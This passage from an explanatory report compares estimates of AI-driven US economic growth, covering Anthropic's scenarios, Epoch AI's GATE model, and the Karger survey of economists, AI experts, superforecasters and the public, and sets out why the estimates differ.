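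The growth rate of 15 per cent could not last long in this model. AI takes over only cognitive work, which earns about 37 per cent of US income. If all of that work became free and the displaced workers and equipment were equally useful elsewhere, output would rise about 2.5-fold, given the model's elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. At 15 per cent a year, that rise would take six years. More investment would raise output further, but people would still have to do the physical work.

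Faster research adds very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would have been without AI, since laboratories still depend on physical work. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in people expecting the technology to be important. But Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios "are not predictions", and attach no probabilities to them. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* also lists criticisms from the outside economists who read a draft. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological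 progress. Anthropic notes that it left out a scenario with highly capable robots.

News reports have sometimes made the extreme case sound like a forecast. Financial Express reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026 that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Clark admitted the number sounded far-fetched but said it followed from the technology continuing to improve.

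Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they thought AI could do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save, then used the model to calculate growth from their answers. Among the 3,259 who answered every question, the median answers implied growth of 5.3 per cent in 2030, and the middle half ranged from 3 to 10 per cent. About 30 per cent expected AI to save no time.

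### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) starts from the supply of computing instead of a fixed share of tasks. In the model, more computing and better algorithms let AI do more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more computing. The extra cost of expanding the capital stock quickly slows this loop, as does the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

In Epoch AI's simulations, growth passes 20 per cent a year once AI can do about a third of tasks. Under the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.3, making a third of tasks free would raise output by up to 78 per cent. That is growth of 21 per cent a year if automation takes three years but only 6 per cent a year if it takes ten, so growth of 20 per cent depends on how quickly tasks are automated as well as how many.

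The link between computing and tasks is the model's weakest point. Nobody has measured how much computing AI would need to do a plumber's job, which would also require a robot. Real investors may also be slower to pay for the expansion than those in the model, who adjust their spending to the returns. Like the growth rates in Anthropic's scenarios, the model's depend on its assumptions, which users can change in an interactive version published by Epoch AI.

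### A survey of economists and AI experts

Karger and colleagues asked people for growth forecasts directly. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast US growth overall, and then again for three possible levels of AI ability at the end of 2030:

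- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that people can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

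AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth for 2025–29 and 2045–49.

| Group | Overall forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5%, 2.5% | 2.0%, 2.0% | 2.6%, 2.8% | 3.3%, 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5%, 3.0% | 2.3%, 2.6% | 3.0%, 4.0% | 3.7%, 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5%, 2.5% | 2.2%, 2.2% | 2.6%, 2.6% | 3.7%, 4.0% |
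| Public | 2.4%, 3.0% | 2.0%, 2.2% | 2.7%, 3.0% | 3.5%, 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. The average of their growth forecasts for the three scenarios in 2025–29, weighted by the chances they gave each, is 2.5 per cent, the same as their overall forecast. If they had expected growth of 20 per cent in the rapid scenario, the weighted average would have been 4.8 per cent. Their low overall forecast therefore depends on how they think capable AI would affect growth, as well as on how likely they think such AI is.

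The economists did expect AI to raise growth. Eight of the nine other forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared, which came from official bodies and private firms, put growth in 2025–29 at 1.9 to 2.1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises why economists did not forecast faster growth. Many pointed out that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Some expected an ageing population and trade wars to offset part of the gain, and several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has.

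### How much depends on full automation

The next table lists these growth rates and the time each would take to multiply output by 100 if it lasted. For Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel, the growth rate is 2 per cent a year plus their TFP gain multiplied by 1.5 to allow for extra investment. Continuous rates have been converted to annual rates.

| Estimate | Work that AI and robots do | Annual growth | Years to a hundredfold |
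|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks, at 2023 abilities | 2.1% | 222 |
| Anthropic, modest | 4% of labour tasks | 2.4% | 192 |
| Aghion and Bunel | More tasks, or larger savings | About 3% | About 150 |
| Economists, rapid AI progress (2045–49) | Able to do most cognitive and physical tasks | 3.5% | 134 |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress (2045–49) | Able to do most cognitive and physical tasks | 5.3% | 89 |
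| Anthropic, substantial | 12% of labour tasks | 5.5% | 85 |
| Anthropic, extreme | 30% of labour tasks, all cognitive | 16.6% | 30 |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | All tasks | 18% | 28 |
| GATE | A third of tasks, and rising | 20% | 25 |
| Binder, after delays and consumption | All tasks, physical output only | 38% | 14 |

Most of the estimates are for the United States, and several describe a single year or a brief transition. The table's 30-year figure for Anthropic's extreme scenario, for example, is only the time output would take to grow a hundredfold at that scenario's growth rate, and cognitive work would run out long before then.

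Lasting growth above 15 per cent a year appears only in estimates that assume machines can eventually do physical work too. This assumption matters more than who makes the estimate. Anton Korinek co-wrote both the 18 per cent case and Anthropic's modest one. Charles Jones helped to write Anthropic's extreme scenario, but his simulation with Christopher Tonetti, in which machines keep improving at their past pace, implies total growth of only about 3.5 per cent.

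O'Neill and colleagues also attribute the gap between high and low estimates largely to whether the forecaster expects AGI, which most economists do not. Computer scientists are more likely to expect machines to do everything. Those in a 2023 survey that O'Neill and colleagues cite gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at all cognitive and physical tasks by 2047.

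The answers to Karger and colleagues' survey seem to contradict this explanation, because economists forecast growth of only 3.5 per cent even in the rapid scenario, which includes most physical work. Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in economists' forecasts for 2025–29, and disagreement about which scenario was likely for only 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

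The rapid scenario falls short of full automation. It describes what AI could do, and respondents were free to assume that firms would be slow to use it. It also covers only "most" tasks, so the remaining ones could still limit growth. Respondents who departed from the description usually assumed slower progress in robotics. Economists also forecast that in this scenario 55 per cent of adults would still be in the labour force in 2050 and workers would earn 45 per cent of income. The survey therefore shows that economists doubt that very capable AI would soon replace most workers, but not how fast they think an economy would grow if it did. Even if AI replaced most workers, growth would depend on how much people saved.

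### What surveys can and cannot measure

A survey's value as a forecast depends on how much the respondents know about the question. None of them has seen an economy with AI as capable as the AI in the rapid scenario. The superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting geopolitical events in tournaments, which is limited evidence that they can forecast growth in the 2040s.

Who responds and how the questions are designed can also affect the answers. Only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference, but people who agree to spend eight hours on a survey may differ from other experts in other ways. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have kept forecasts close to those rates.

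Some forecasts were more extreme than the medians. A quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of at least 10 per cent a year for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario. At 10 per cent a year, output would grow a hundredfold in about 48 years. The median economist gave a range of 1 to 7 per cent for the same period, with a one in ten chance of growth above 7 per cent.

Expectations of AI may be changing faster than expectations of growth. When a separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent in the main survey. The panel's growth forecasts for that scenario were similar to the main survey's, at 3.0 per cent for 2025–29 and 4.0 per cent for 2045–49. The panels contained different people, so the higher probability may not mean that economists changed their minds.

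Survey questions that don't ask for numbers are even harder to compare. In October 2026 the Financial Times surveyed 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States, and 54 per cent expected AI to bring significant economic and productivity gains to many or almost all G20 countries within a decade, according to Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*. Gains could be "significant" and still be very small compared with explosive growth. The World Bank expects world productivity to grow by about 0.8 per cent a year this decade, so an extra half a percentage point a year would be a large improvement. Exame's *IA pode impulsionar economias do G20 além de EUA e China* (2026) reports that most respondents did not expect a large or lasting rise in unemployment, so they were probably not imagining full automation.

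By 2030, researchers will be able to check the forecasts for 2025–29. However, economists' forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios differ by only 1.3 percentage points, and a recession or boom could change growth by as much. The check will be a better test of Anthropic's extreme scenario, since nobody could mistake 15 per cent growth for an ordinary boom. It will provide little evidence about the forecasts for 2045–49 under rapid progress, especially if AI progress turns out to be slower.
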